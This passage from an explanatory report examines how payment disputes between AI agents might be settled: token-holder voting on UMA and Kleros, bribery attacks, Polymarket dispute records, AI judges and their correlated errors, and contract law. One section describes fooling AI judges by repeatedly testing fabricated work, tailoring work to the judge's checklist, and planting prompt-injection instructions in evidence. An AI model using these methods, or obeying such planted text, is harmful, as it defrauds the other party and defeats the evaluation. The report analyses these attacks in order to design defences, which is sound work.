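| "Real" (false), without the promise | $0 | $1 |
| "Real" (false), with the promise | $1.01 | $1 |

Given the promise, each voter earns more by casting the false vote, whatever the others do. If all 11 do so, "real" wins and the provider owes them nothing. Even if the attack fails, the provider owes at most $5.05, because no more than five voters can be in the minority.

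Buterin (2015) credits this scheme to Andrew Miller in *The P + epsilon Attack*. It works even on voters who are sure it will fail, because the attacker has to pay them only if it fails. A year earlier, Buterin considered a cruder attack in which someone with 1 percent of the votes announces a false answer and offers a tiny reward for joining in, but dismissed it as absurd in practice because it is hard to dislodge an answer that everyone expects everyone else to give.

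Large deposits help somewhat. If each voter also puts up $20 and loses it for voting with the minority, the provider has to promise each voter more than $21 and needs about $105 to back those promises. A successful attack still costs nothing, so deposits only exclude attackers who can't raise the capital. Buterin also considered a plan in which just under half the voters take the bribe and the true answer still wins, but each remaining voter gains by switching, and the false answer wins once enough of them do. He pointed out that Bitcoin mining has the same theoretical weakness and has survived, perhaps because enough participants behave altruistically to make an attacker doubt it would succeed.

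Voters can also settle on a wrong answer without any bribe. Suppose it costs $10 to check the file, and experience suggests that most disputed files are invented. If everyone expects the others to vote "invented" without checking, a voter who spends the $10 and finds real prices will lose by voting truthfully. Because the payments reward voters for correctly predicting the other votes, they reward the truth only as long as voters expect one another to check.

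### What it costs to capture a vote

Polymarket sends its disputes to UMA, a project whose token holders vote on them. UMA summed up the economics of its first version in one condition:

cost of corruption > profit from corruption

An attacker can control an oracle's answers by buying 51 percent of the tokens that vote. To make this unprofitable, those tokens must cost more than the most an attacker could take from all the contracts that rely on the answers. If those contracts could yield $50 million, all the tokens that vote must together be worth more than about $100 million.

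UMA's *Known Issues* lists two gaps in this guarantee. A contract can use the oracle's answers without registering, so the total profit may be higher than anyone has calculated, as with the Paris thermometer.

The other gap is that bribing voters may cost far less than buying their tokens. In UMA's model, each token is worth 1 and becomes worthless if the vote is corrupted. Honest voters share a reward of r per token when everyone votes honestly, or 2r when only half do. A bribe slightly above 2r per token is therefore enough to buy half the votes. Small holders accept it even though the token may collapse, because each one's vote hardly changes the chance of a collapse. UMA proposes that holders respond by raising the honest reward above any bribe. They would have to do so before the corrupted vote ended, and the attacker could then offer a larger bribe.

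Liu and colleagues applied a similar condition to individual Polymarket questions. If an attacker could gain π from a wrong answer and needs a share α of the votes to force it through, the stake behind the vote should be at least

π/α

With UMA's threshold of 65 percent, a question worth $10 million to an attacker needs about $15.4 million in stake to protect it. The same tokens can't fully protect several such questions at once, because an attacker that corrupts all of them can lose its stake only once. Liu and colleagues considered each question separately and found that in 24 of 3,029 challenged markets, the possible gain exceeded the stake needed to control the vote. They measured the gain as all the money bet on the question, which is more than one attacker is likely to collect.

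If a majority of voters lies successfully, UMA penalises the honest minority and leaves the majority's stake intact. The attackers would lose money only if the token's price fell. Liu and colleagues propose a second review that can confiscate the stake behind a false majority and use it to compensate the victims. The review would not reverse the payout, and it requires trust in the reviewers.

### How UMA and Kleros work

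UMA's oracle is optimistic, like the challenge method for checking computations, but its disputes can end in a vote. For a Polymarket question, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Polymarket's contract sends UMA the question and the rules for answering it.
2. A proposer submits an answer with a bond, typically $750.
3. If nobody disputes the answer within a set window, it becomes final. A challenger has to post an equal bond.
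4. A first dispute usually cancels the request and starts a new one. If someone disputes the next answer too, the question goes to UMA's token holders.
5. Holders who have staked tokens get 24 hours to submit hidden votes and another 24 hours to reveal them. Votes count in proportion to stake.

UMA's *DVM 2.0* requires at least 5 million tokens to take part in a vote and 65 percent of all staked tokens to agree. Otherwise the question moves to the next round, and after four such moves it can be dropped. A holder loses 0.1 percent of its stake for each wrong or missed vote, and the holders who voted correctly share the lost tokens.

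This penalty gives small holders little reason to do research. Someone with $1,000 staked loses $1 by voting wrongly. Liu and colleagues price a careful 20-minute check at $4, so checking makes sense only for a holder with roughly $4,000 or more at stake. A smaller holder is better off guessing how large holders will vote, and voters are free to discuss a case before they commit their votes.

Kleros, an arbitration service that also runs on a blockchain, uses small juries instead. People stake its token in a court for a particular kind of dispute, and the system draws jurors at random, with chances proportional to their stake. The jurors, often three at first, read the parties' evidence and vote.

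| | UMA | Kleros |
|---|---|---|
| Who votes | Every holder who has staked tokens | A few jurors drawn by lot |
| Appeal | None after the token vote | A larger jury each time |
| Who loses money | Holders who vote wrongly or not at all | Jurors who disagree with the final ruling |

Each appeal roughly doubles the jury, from 3 to 7 to 15. An attacker with 20 percent of the stake has about a 10 percent chance of controlling a jury of three, 3 percent for a jury of seven and 0.4 percent for one of 15. Since the last ruling determines which of the earlier jurors lose money, a juror has to consider how a later, larger jury would rule. Buterin's 2015 article discusses a similar arrangement, in which each round of voting decides who earns the reward for the previous round. An attacker then has to corrupt the later rounds too, but if voters expect the attacker to succeed in a future round, they have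 a reason to vote with the attacker now.

Appeals are expensive. If each juror needs $10 to check the price file, the first jury costs $30 and the first appeal another $70, for a total of $100, the full price of the job.

### What Polymarket's record can and can't show

Polymarket provides by far the largest body of evidence on how such votes work. *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (Nechepurenko, 2026) reconstructs its history from blockchain records up to 30 November 2025. By then, Polymarket's contracts had sent 184,148 requests to UMA's oracles, proposers had submitted 159,447 answers, and challengers had disputed 1,604 of those answers, or 1 percent. Only 253 of the disputes concerned a repeated request, the stage at which token holders usually take over. Settlement came a median of 2.8 to 3.7 days after such a dispute, depending on the version of the contract.

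UMA's *The Economics of Truth* (2025) presents a similar figure, 98.6 percent of answers without a dispute, as a sign that the incentives work. This is weak evidence of accuracy, because a wrong answer leads to a dispute only if somebody notices it in time and thinks it worth risking the bond. If we ignore any share of the proposer's bond, a trader who stands to lose $100 from a wrong answer would need to be at least 88 percent sure of winning for it to make sense to risk $750. Traders with millions at stake will watch closely, but perhaps nobody will check the answer to a small question.

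Between September and November 2025, the first answer also matched the final one in more than 99.7 percent of settled cases on the newest contracts. Nearly all of these answers matched by definition, because an undisputed answer becomes final automatically. Nechepurenko warns against reading the figure as an accuracy rate.

Many disputes concern the timing of an answer rather than its accuracy. Liu and colleagues found that 54 percent of 3,323 UMA votes held before June 2026 ended in "too early", meaning the proposer had answered before the rules allowed it. The answer may have turned out to be correct later.

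Polymarket can also clarify a question after people have begun to bet on it. Nechepurenko counted 1,549 official clarifications, which affected 1,350 questions. Matching them with the requests they applied to gives 1,711 pairs. In 83 percent of these, the clarification came after the request but before anyone had proposed an answer. Polymarket usually creates the request when it opens the question, long before the event, so this timing is less troubling than it sounds. The 13 percent in which the clarification came after a proposal or a restart are more troubling. In 51 pairs it came after the oracle had settled the request, although the records don't show that any of these changed a payout.

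In an agreement between two agents, the right to clarify the terms would be as valuable as the right to release the money. A client with that right could reject a file that had met the test on Friday by announcing on Saturday that "from $14.20" never counted as a price.

### A captured vote and an unclear question

As of March 2025, Polymarket's users had traded about $7 million on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April. Liu and colleagues report that someone proposed "Yes" as the outcome although no qualifying agreement existed. A challenger disputed the answer, but token holders voted to uphold it, and the holders of "Yes" collected the money. The two governments signed a deal on 30 April, after the market's deadline.

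According to press reports at the time, a single holder with three accounts cast about 5 million tokens, roughly a quarter of the votes. Polymarket called the episode unprecedented, according to The Block, but paid no refunds. About a month later, UMA published *The Economics of Truth*, which argues that its incentives make honesty the most profitable strategy.

A quarter of the votes is far below UMA's 65 percent threshold, so many other holders must have voted "Yes" as well. Some may have misread the rules, and others may have expected the largest holder to win and voted the same way to avoid the penalty for being in the minority. Buterin anticipated this in 2014, writing that a coalition with 49 percent of the votes could announce a false answer and others would follow out of fear of being left out. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (Saguillo, Kiffer and Suarez-Tangil, 2025) also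 warns that large UMA holders can influence outcomes. Five holders with 13 percent of the stake each could together reach the threshold.

The summer's big dispute was over what counts as a suit. Traders had bet more than $200 million on whether Volodymyr Zelensky would wear one before July. In late June he came to a NATO summit in a black jacket and matching trousers, which several news outlets called a suit, while others disagreed. The rules required a consensus of credible reporting, and Polymarket clarified that there was none. UMA's voters settled on "No", which infuriated traders who had seen photographs of the outfit.

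Both disputes led to accusations that large holders had rigged the vote, but they call for different remedies. In the minerals case, anyone could confirm from public sources that there was no deal, so a reviewer outside the vote could have corrected the result. In the suit case, a reviewer would have had to work from the same photographs and the same vague word as the voters. Liu and colleagues exclude such questions from their security proof, since confiscating stake for a wrong vote is pointless when nobody can tell which vote was right.

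Unclear questions keep coming up:

- The 2024 World Blitz chess championship ended with two winners, but Saguillo and colleagues note that Polymarket's format could record only one.
- In June 2026, Dina (2026), in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*, reported a dispute over whether an interim agreement with Iran counted as "permanent" peace.
- Traders also fought over a company's sale of bitcoin that took place before a deadline but became public only afterwards.

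*Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, July 2026) reports on a lawsuit that accuses Polymarket of running a resolution process open to manipulation.

In August 2025, new Polymarket questions began using a version of UMA's oracle that can restrict proposals to approved addresses. Nechepurenko found two updates to the default list of approved proposers but could not determine which requests enforced it, and Polymarket's documentation still described proposing as open to anyone. Challengers disputed 0.3 percent of first proposals on contracts that use this version, compared with 2.6 percent on an earlier version. Better proposers may explain some of the difference, but the newer contracts also cover a different period and mix of questions.

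The restriction concentrates proposing among a few addresses. In November 2025, one address submitted 45 percent of the proposals on the newer contracts, and the top five submitted 71 percent. The restriction should reduce premature answers, but it would not have changed the minerals vote, where a challenger objected to the bad proposal and the token holders then approved it.

Polymarket's contracts also let administrators pause a question or, after a safety period, settle it by hand. Nechepurenko counted 17 pauses or flags and ten administrative events, so the company has rarely used these powers. Users still have to trust the company as well as the voters.

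### Whether votes suit agents' jobs

On UMA's usual terms, a challenger would have to risk $750 to dispute a $100 price file. A platform could set a smaller bond, but somebody would still have to pay for the voters' time. Liu and colleagues calculate that if a check costs each voter about $1, rewards of about $120 would attract enough stake for 99 percent of the markets they could secure. That is modest for a question with millions of dollars at stake, but it is more than the $100 price of the file.

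A small job needs much less stake. By the same formula, $154 is enough to protect a $100 payment, and one voter could supply all of it. The job would then have a single bonded evaluator, without the independent opinions that make a vote attractive.

Delay is a problem too. Polymarket Guide's *Voting* explains that a dispute raised during one voting cycle waits up to 48 hours for the next, which takes another 48. A client that needs its prices on Friday could wait until Tuesday, and by then many of the suppliers' pages may have changed.

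The voters would also need to see the file. Anyone can become a UMA voter by staking tokens, so the client would be publishing the data it had paid for, along with any confidential instructions. A small jury could receive the file privately, but outsiders couldn't check its ruling.

The most serious problem is that agents' jobs often leave no public record. Voters on the minerals deal could read the news, but voters on the price job would have to know what 1,000 suppliers were charging on Thursday and whether the provider had asked them. Without that evidence, the truth is no longer a focal point, and voters will look for something else to agree on, such as how plausible the prices look or which party has the better reputation. If the provider used an attested program that saved every page, voters would have evidence, but an ordinary program could then settle most of the dispute without them.

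Votes make more sense for large jobs with public results. Suppose a client offers $50,000 for a software repair, to be paid only if the maintainers of a public project accept it by a certain date. Voters can check the project's history, and a $750 bond is 1.5 percent of the price. If the terms are clear, the two sides may never need the vote, because each can predict the result.

If many agents used the same voting system, though, the security condition would apply to all their jobs together. Nobody would buy a majority of UMA's tokens to steal $100, but if a million $100 jobs were open, whoever controlled the vote could steal $100 million. For small private jobs, a single evaluator that can read the file in confidence is cheaper and faster, and it can be an AI agent, as on Virtuals.

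## AI judges

An AI judge is a language model that rules on whether a party met its obligations. It costs little to run. Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, puts the cost of UMA's own AI system for answering oracle questions at about half a cent per question. That cost is negligible for a 100-dollar price file and bearable even for a ten-cent purchase.

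If the client in the price job objected to the file, a typical procedure would run like this:

1. A program assembles the case: the terms, the file, each side's statement and evidence, and instructions on what to decide.
2. The model reads all of it and returns a verdict in a fixed format, such as "pass" or "fail" for each term.
3. Another program reads the verdict and sends the escrow a signed approval or rejection.
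4. If the rules allow appeals, the money waits until the time for appealing has run out.

A judge that has only the file can assess whether $14.20 is a plausible price, but it needs outside evidence to determine whether the supplier charged it. Some designs let the judge search the web, where it may find pages that have changed since Thursday or that one of the parties controls. Others run a single search and give every judge the same results. This makes the ruling easier to repeat, but if the search misses the supplier's page, all the judges will rule without it.

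The program that reads an AI judge's verdict can also change who gets paid. Sun and colleagues sent 1,920 AI rulings through an escrow twice, using a different program to read them each time. The first accepted only a bare score and rejected 232 rulings, so the escrow refunded the money in those cases when it expired. The second ignored any text around the score and could read 91 of those 232 rulings. Of these, 67 led to payments, including 40 for answers that human raters had scored below the standard.

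### Designs in use and on paper

Virtuals already uses single evaluator agents, while GenLayer gives the decision to a committee. On GenLayer's blockchain, each validator (a computer that processes transactions) runs an AI model. One validator, the leader, proposes a result. The others work on the case separately and submit encrypted votes. If a majority agrees, the result stands unless someone appeals within a set period. An appeal goes to a new, larger group of validators, and there can be several appeals before a final round settles the matter.

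Models often word the same conclusion differently, so the developer of each contract has to define what counts as agreement. The developer can require identical outputs, write a custom test, or have another model decide whether the outputs match. Requiring identical outputs is reasonable if the answer is just "pay" or "refund". Having a model compare longer answers adds another AI judgment that can be wrong.

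GenLayer presents this as a working system, but its description gives no caseload or error rate. The Sociable's *GenLayer, 26 companies launch Internet Court for AI agent disputes* (2026) reports that on 10 July 2026 a group of 27 companies led by the GenLayer Foundation launched Internet Court, an open standard that combines payment, escrow and dispute resolution. The launch shows that companies are interested, but not that agents have brought any cases.

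Agents also have to agree on the judge's instructions. *RFC*, a request for comments that a developer posted on an Ethereum forum in 2026, proposes that both sides sign a "procedure manifest" with their contract. The manifest fixes the following:

- the requirements, broken down into items that a model can assess
- the model, its exact prompt, the number of runs and the way to combine them
- the evidence that each side may submit
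- the side that wins if the answer is unclear
- what happens to the money after each possible ruling

A contract without a complete manifest couldn't go to arbitration under the scheme. Because the judge is cheap to run, the provider could try it before delivering and the client before objecting, so they would have little reason to start a dispute in clear cases.

The manifest is still a draft, and the discussion of it shows how hard it is to specify a procedure completely. One example in the draft used three judges with five runs each, and applied a default rule in the client's favour whenever confidence in a requirement fell below 0.7. A commenter constructed five runs with an average confidence of 0.81 and a median of 0.69. The draft didn't specify which figure to use, so the same runs could result in payment to the provider if the average was used or a refund to the client if the median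 was used.

The September 2026 version drops the confidence scores. If the judges disagree at all, it treats the case as unresolved and applies an outcome the parties chose beforehand. That choice can greatly affect how often an honest provider loses. If unresolved cases end in a refund, and each of three judges independently fails good work 10 percent of the time, an honest provider would lose about 27 percent of its cases.

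Rerunning a judge can also change the result. Another commenter had used a model with fixed settings to approve deliveries and saw about 4 percent of verdicts change on a second run. Most of these were borderline cases, which are the most likely to end in a dispute. This is one person's experience, but Sun and colleagues also found some models unstable. When they repeated requests to the least stable model they reached through a commercial service, five of 12 results changed. None changed when they repeated 96 requests to models running on their own computers.

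A party that can choose which run counts could exploit variation in a judge's rulings between runs. If a judge has a 30 percent chance of ruling for the provider on each run, a provider that makes five runs and submits the best one wins 83 percent of the time. The next version of the manifest may specify in advance which runs count.

Circle, which issues the stablecoin USDC, plans to have AI jurors or arbitrators hear disputes over agents' work on its Arc blockchain, alongside human arbitrators. The plan also involves staking. Chief executive Jeremy Allaire outlined the project in an interview published on 17 October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Circle CEO Describes Arc Project to Settle AI-Agent Payment Disputes*. He did not present the service as already available, and the article doesn't explain how the AI and human arbitrators would divide the cases.

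In *Evidence Markets*, Hossain, Andrade and colleagues (2026) propose that an AI model check each piece of evidence by default, and that anyone who disagrees can stake money to dispute the result. They argue that checking a solution is easier than producing one. That is often true of reasoning, but fully checking the price file means looking up all 1,000 prices again.

### How often AI judges are right

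*Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) tested five models on 259 Polymarket questions that had been disputed at least once before settlement. The models could search the web. Each answered every question three times, and the majority answer counted. DeepSeek V3.1, Qwen Max and Claude 4.5 Sonnet agreed with the official outcome 88 to 90 percent of the time, and two OpenAI models agreed 78 and 71 percent of the time.

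These figures measure agreement with earlier rulings, which can be wrong. For example, UMA voters wrongly ruled that there was a Ukrainian minerals deal, so a model that correctly found no deal would be scored as wrong.

The comparison has two other problems. The researchers told the models to use only information from before the ruling, but nothing else kept a model from reading a news story about the result. Since a first dispute usually just restarts the request, some of the 259 questions may also never have reached UMA's voters. For those, the models were agreeing with a second proposal that nobody had challenged.

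Wen and colleagues also tested whether models could predict from a question's wording whether it would lead to a dispute. The best of the four models was right 57 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Agents therefore can't rely on a model to flag dispute-prone terms before they sign.

Kota used 1,189 questions from Kalshi, whose staff settle them from sources that the rules name in advance. This makes the outcomes a more reliable benchmark, though they are still one company's judgment. Kota tested DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3 and an OpenAI model labeled GPT-5 nano in some parts of the thesis and GPT-4o in others. For each question, all three models received the same set of up to ten search results. Each was right 81 to 82 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for always answering "no". When Kota combined the models' answers, giving more weight to confident ones, accuracy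 was 93 percent on questions about sports but 58 percent on questions about companies.

Some of the mistakes came from missing evidence. One question asked whether the S&P 500 share index would rise above 6,699.99 points by a certain date. It did, but all three models answered "no" because the search had returned only old forecasts and no report of the rise. A judge in the price job could make the same mistake by treating a missing supplier page as proof that the provider invented the price. The models in this test are well behind the best ones available now, and newer models should misread less evidence and notice more gaps, but they still can't read a page that the search didn't find.

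Prediction markets are settled by whether something happened, but clients often want to know whether work is good enough. Sun and colleagues tested how well AI models judge this, using 120 existing answers to users' requests that people had scored for helpfulness from 0 to 4. They counted the 48 answers with a score of at least 3 as good and the other 72 as bad. Fourteen models then scored the answers without seeing the human ratings, and a score of 3 or more counted as approval. The table shows the results for four models from the same family.

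| Model | Bad answers approved (of 72) | Good answers not approved (of 48) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 2B | 57 | 4 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 28 | 17 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 19 | 19 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 16 | 25 |

The stricter models approved payment for less bad work but also withheld it for more good work. In the price job, penalties stop working once the rate at which a judge rejects honest files exceeds about 42 percent of the rate at which it catches invented ones. At the error rates in the table, the three stricter models exceed that limit, at 54 to 67 percent. The most lenient model is just under it, at 40 percent, but it misses so much bad work that the penalty would have to be between 340 and 380 dollars.

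These rates may not apply to price files, which are either real or invented. Helpfulness is a matter of degree, and people would also disagree about many answers near the cutoff. But judging a written report or a website design is more like judging these answers than checking whether a price file is real.

### Why a committee helps less than its size suggests

GenLayer bases its committees on Condorcet's jury theorem. If judges make mistakes independently and each is right more often than not, a majority vote is more reliable than any one of them. With seven independent judges that each err 10 percent of the time, the majority errs in about 0.3 percent of cases. But AI models often learn from similar data, and judges in the same case read the same evidence, so they tend to make the same mistakes.

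Sun and colleagues calculate how much this matters. Let e be each judge's error rate, and r the correlation between the errors of any two judges, which is 0 if the errors are independent and close to 1 if they nearly always coincide. The effective number of judges is then

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

where n is the actual number. Seven judges with r = 0.3 count as 7/2.8 = 2.5 judges. However many more join, the effective number stays below 1/r, or about 3.3.

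The share of wrong votes varies from case to case, with variance

σ² = e(1 − e) / (effective number of judges)

and the chance that the majority is wrong is at most

σ² / (σ² + (½ − e)²)

For seven judges with e = 0.1 and r = 0.3, σ² is 0.09/2.5 = 0.036 and the bound is 0.036/(0.036 + 0.16), or about 18 percent. A single judge errs 10 percent of the time, so the bound doesn't show that the committee is more accurate than one judge.

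The committee can even be wrong more often than a single judge. Suppose that four of the seven judges are wrong together in 13 percent of cases, with the group of four varying from case to case, and that exactly one judge is wrong in another 18 percent. Each judge still errs 10 percent of the time and the correlation is still about 0.3, but the majority is wrong in 13 percent of cases.

A shared blind spot is a more natural pattern. If seven judges all give the same answer from a common source in 30 percent of cases and decide independently in the rest, their majority errs about 3.2 percent of the time. That is better than a single judge's 10 percent, but more than ten times the error rate of seven independent judges. Adding more judges can't bring the rate below 3 percent, which is the share of common-source cases (r) times a single judge's error rate (e).

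Kota measured even higher correlations between the models' errors, from 0.53 to 0.69. When DeepSeek was wrong, Llama was also wrong 77 percent of the time. At a correlation of 0.6, three judges are equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. If the three models had erred independently, a majority vote would have been right about 91 percent of the time. It was actually right 82.9 percent of the time, half a percentage point better than the best single model. In 114 of the majority's 203 errors, all three models gave the same wrong answer, so no voting rule could have corrected them.

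Voting does harm when most judges are wrong more often than right on a certain kind of case. In the trial by Sun and colleagues, five of the eight models they ran on their own computers approved more than half of the bad answers. The typical majority committee approved 44 or 45 of the 72 bad answers, whether it had one, three, five or seven members.

The voting rule can also matter more than the number of judges. Adding a third model to a pair that had approved 17 bad answers reduced the number of bad answers approved to 13 when all three had to agree, but raised it to 34 when a majority was enough. The unanimous committee also withheld payment for more good answers.

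Committees are more useful for finding doubtful cases. In Kota's test, the majority answer was right 88 percent of the time when all three models agreed and 58 percent when they split. When they agreed with high confidence, which happened on 47 percent of the questions, their answer was right 98 percent of the time. Kota suggests settling only those cases automatically and sending the rest to people.

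AI could probably settle a smaller share of real disputes, because people seldom fight over easy cases. An arbiter that is right 58 percent of the time would barely work in Schwartzbach's escrow, where each side backs its claim with a wager. For a 100-dollar job, the wager would have to be between about 73 and 137 dollars.

### Judges that someone is trying to fool

None of these trials included a party trying to win. A provider that faces an AI judge will write its file, log and statement to get a pass, so error rates measured on neutral material may be far too low.

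The provider may be able to fool the judge by repeated attempts, without a clever argument. Suppose each invented price file has an independent one-in-ten chance of wrongly passing. If the provider knows the model and the prompt, as it would under a procedure manifest, it can invent files and test them privately until one passes. At 5 dollars a file, this costs about 50 dollars on average, plus a few cents for running the judge. The provider then makes about 50 dollars on the job, compared with 40 dollars for honest work. Keeping the judge's prompt secret would prevent such testing, but honest parties could then not predict the ruling.

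A commenter on *RFC* warned that a provider can also tailor its work to the judge's checklist, for example by adding a plausible source to every invented price.

A party can also plant instructions to the judge in its evidence, perhaps where a human reader wouldn't notice them. This technique, called prompt injection, can work because a language model receives both its own instructions and the parties' documents as text and may not distinguish between them. Sun and colleagues cite an experiment in which prompt injection changed how a shopping agent built on AP2 ranked products, and tests in which the wording of product listings affected what agents bought. These results show that agents that spend money can be manipulated through the text they read, but they don't establish how often a planted instruction would win a payment dispute.

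There is some evidence on ordinary persuasion. Kota cites a study in which models showed sycophancy, a tendency to give in to social pressure, in 58 percent of cases. Judges in Kota's own test were much harder to persuade. In a second experiment, each model read the other two models' anonymous reasoning and could then change its answer. Only 88 of 3,567 answers changed, but all three models had agreed from the start on 1,002 of the 1,189 questions, so they had little reason to change most of their answers.

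Accuracy in this second experiment was only 76 percent. Kota attributes this to confident but mistaken models persuading the others, but the discussion had little net effect on accuracy. It turned 45 right answers into wrong ones and 43 wrong answers into right ones. The models were already less accurate before they saw one another's reasoning. When all three initially agreed, they were right 80 percent of the time, compared with 88 percent in the experiment without discussion, so something else must have differed between the two experiments.

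One defence is to limit what the judge reads. Sun and colleagues prove that the wording of an agent's bid can't change the decision if a fixed procedure decides from a standard list of facts, and bids with the same facts always produce the same list. The same reasoning would apply to verdicts. In the price job, the judge might receive only each supplier's name, the price in the file and the price on a saved page, without the provider's comments. But something has to extract those facts from the evidence, and if another language model does it, a planted instruction could fool that model instead.

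Larger bonds make a judge's operator harder to bribe, but a provider can still fool the model without paying the operator. Sun and colleagues show that if an attacker can either buy votes or cause a shared error, the cost of the cheaper method limits the committee's security. If a file that fools every judge costs 50 dollars to produce, a committee with 10,000 dollars in bonds is no safer than one with 50 dollars in bonds.

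An appeal to a larger committee does little good if the new judges run similar models and read the same text. Different evidence or a different kind of judge would help more. Circle's plan to include human arbitrators makes sense because an instruction planted in the text that works on every model is unlikely to work on a person.

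## Human arbitration, courts and liability

An agent is not a legal person, so a dispute taken outside the software is between the two principals. A judge or a human arbitrator (someone the parties choose to rule in private, whose decision courts will usually enforce) has to decide what one principal owes the other.

### Who is bound when two agents agree

American law allowed programs to make contracts long before language models existed. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, "electronic agents" can form a contract by interacting, even if nobody reviewed their actions or the resulting terms. The federal E-SIGN Act gives electronic signatures legal effect. UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on trade law, extended the recognition of automated contracts to cross-border trade in its 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting, which has no legal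 force in a country until that country enacts it. The American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* (2026) cites all three as existing legal support for trade between agents.

The provider's principal in the price job therefore can't escape the contract just because no person saw the order. Blaming the software is also unlikely to work. Gilbert + Tobin's *Agentic Commerce* describes how Air Canada told a tribunal that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website, and Air Canada had to compensate a customer for the chatbot's wrong advice.

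It is harder to tell which terms the principals accepted. FBT Gibbons' *Contracting by Agent* points out that the law of assent developed around people who browse, review and click, whereas an agent spreads these acts over time and across several systems. If the provider's website limited the provider's liability to $10, and the client's agent downloaded that page without taking the limit into account, a court would have to decide whether the client had agreed to the limit.

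### When an agent errs or exceeds its instructions

Suppose the client's agent mistakenly agrees to pay 10,000 dollars for the file instead of 100. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) explains when one party's mistake can release that party from a contract, following the Restatement, an influential summary of American contract law. The mistake must concern a basic assumption behind the deal and seriously harm the mistaken party, and that party must not bear the risk of the mistake. Also, either the other side must have had reason to know of the mistake, or enforcing the contract must be unconscionable.

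A provider has reason to suspect a price 100 times too high, but not a price of 130 dollars. The condition about risk is less predictable, because a court might hold that a principal accepts the risk of mistakes when it lets an agent sign without approval.

If the provider is also an agent, perhaps nobody on its side knew anything. Singapore's Court of Appeal faced a similar problem in 2020, after trading programs on the Quoine exchange swapped cryptocurrencies at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine wanted the court to treat a program's knowledge as its user's, as Gilbert + Tobin explain. The court instead looked at what the programmer had known, and ruled that Quoine should not have reversed the trades. That approach works for a program with fixed rules, but nobody decides in advance how a language model will respond to a particular offer, so there may be no programmer's knowledge to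 examine.

Under agency law, a principal is bound by an agent's agreement if it gave the agent permission, or if its own conduct led the other side to reasonably believe that it had. Suppose the principal set a limit of 50 dollars and the agent agreed to pay 100. A provider that saw a signed limit of 200 dollars would have a good claim, but one that saw a limit of 50 would not. If the provider saw only a wallet with enough money in it, it is unclear whether the principal is bound. Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* (2025) treats the user's liability for an agent's transactions as an open question under existing law.

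Desai (2026) argues that software engineering can address several of these problems, and arguably constrain an AI agent more strongly than the law disciplines a human one. For example, a payment server that blocks every transfer above 50 dollars prevents overspending, but it can't prevent the agent from accepting bad terms within that limit.

The American Arbitration Association's *When AI Agents Transact, What Happens Next?* summarises a paper by Bridget McCormack, then its president, and the law professor David Hoffman. They expect courts to apply doctrines not designed for AI agents, with costly and unpredictable results. The association has an interest in this forecast because it sells an alternative to courts, but the uncertainty about mistakes and authority supports the forecast.

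### Proving which terms applied

On 24 June 2026 the association and Integra Ledger, a blockchain company that serves the legal industry, launched the Legal Context Protocol. Google, IBM and Circle are among the founding contributors. The protocol is an open standard for recording the terms of a transaction:

1. A service posts a small file at a standard address on its website, with a link to its terms.
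2. Before committing, the client's agent downloads the terms for this transaction and checks them against the fingerprint that the service quoted.
3. If the agent goes ahead, the fingerprint becomes part of the payment record, and each side keeps a copy of the terms.
4. In a dispute, either side can recompute the fingerprint from its copy and show that it matches.

Neither side can then secretly change the terms after delivery. The terms can also name the governing law and a procedure for disputes. But in a pre-launch draft of the Legal Context Protocol, the link to the terms is the only required field, so a service can follow the standard without naming an arbitrator. At its most basic level, the draft treats going ahead with a purchase as implicit consent, which raises the earlier question of whether a court would find assent. Higher levels add the fingerprint and then a digital signature.

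The American Arbitration Association states that the protocol does not make an agreement enforceable. The published summary of its podcast with McCormack, *Who Governs Contracts Between AI Agents?*, adds that the protocol doesn't fix model mistakes or resolve questions about an agent's authority. In the price job, the protocol could prove that the terms called for "1,000 current supplier prices". An arbitrator would still have to decide whether a list price counts as current when the client qualifies for a discount, and whether the provider looked anything up.

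### AP2 records and card refunds

Because the signed mandates in Google's AP2 protocol record permission, they would help with some complaints about the price job much more than others.

| Complaint | What the AP2 records can show |
|---|---|
| "I never authorised this" | The principal's signed permission, unless someone stole the key |
| "My agent spent too much" | The signed limit and the amount paid |
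| "My agent ordered the wrong thing" | The wording of the order, but not what the principal meant by it |
| "The file never arrived" | The order and the payment, but not the delivery |
| "The prices are invented" | Nothing about where the prices came from |

A client that paid by card could ask for a chargeback, in which the bank that issued the card takes the payment back from the seller through the card network. The seller can contest this with evidence. Card networks distinguish between unauthorised payments, goods that never arrived and goods that don't match their description. AP2 records would mainly help a seller answer a claim that the payment was unauthorised. A client that received invented prices would instead claim that the file didn't match its description, and the bank would be no better able than any other evaluator to find out whether the provider had looked up the prices.

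A dishonest client could also use a chargeback to recover the price of a good file that it has kept. An x402 payment in stablecoins has no issuing bank, so the client cannot request a chargeback. Once an escrow has released the money, the client can recover it only if the provider pays it back, voluntarily or under a court order.

### A proposal to split disputes in two

*ADRP* (Stone, 2026) proposes a dispute procedure for agents. Stone wrote it for SwarmSync.AI, the vendor behind the VCAP settlement draft, and it is not an adopted internet standard. Agents can flag a problem, but only their principals can file a dispute.

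The draft separates disputes that a program can settle from disputes about meaning. A program handles broken signatures, expired permissions, actions outside the agent's mandate, and outside data that contradicts the record. Arbitrators handle poor quality, unclear terms, and work that meets the formal terms but doesn't suit its purpose. If a supplier's signed quote shows $15.60 and the provider's log records a quote of $14.20, a program can detect the contradiction. Arbitrators would decide whether "from $14.20" is a price.

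In Stone's example, an agent ordered to book a hotel in "Portland" spends 250 dollars on a room in Maine, when its principal meant Oregon. The signatures are valid, but the arbitrators find the order ambiguous and return 175 dollars to the principal. The principal also loses half of its 25-dollar filing fee, so its total loss is 87.50 dollars.

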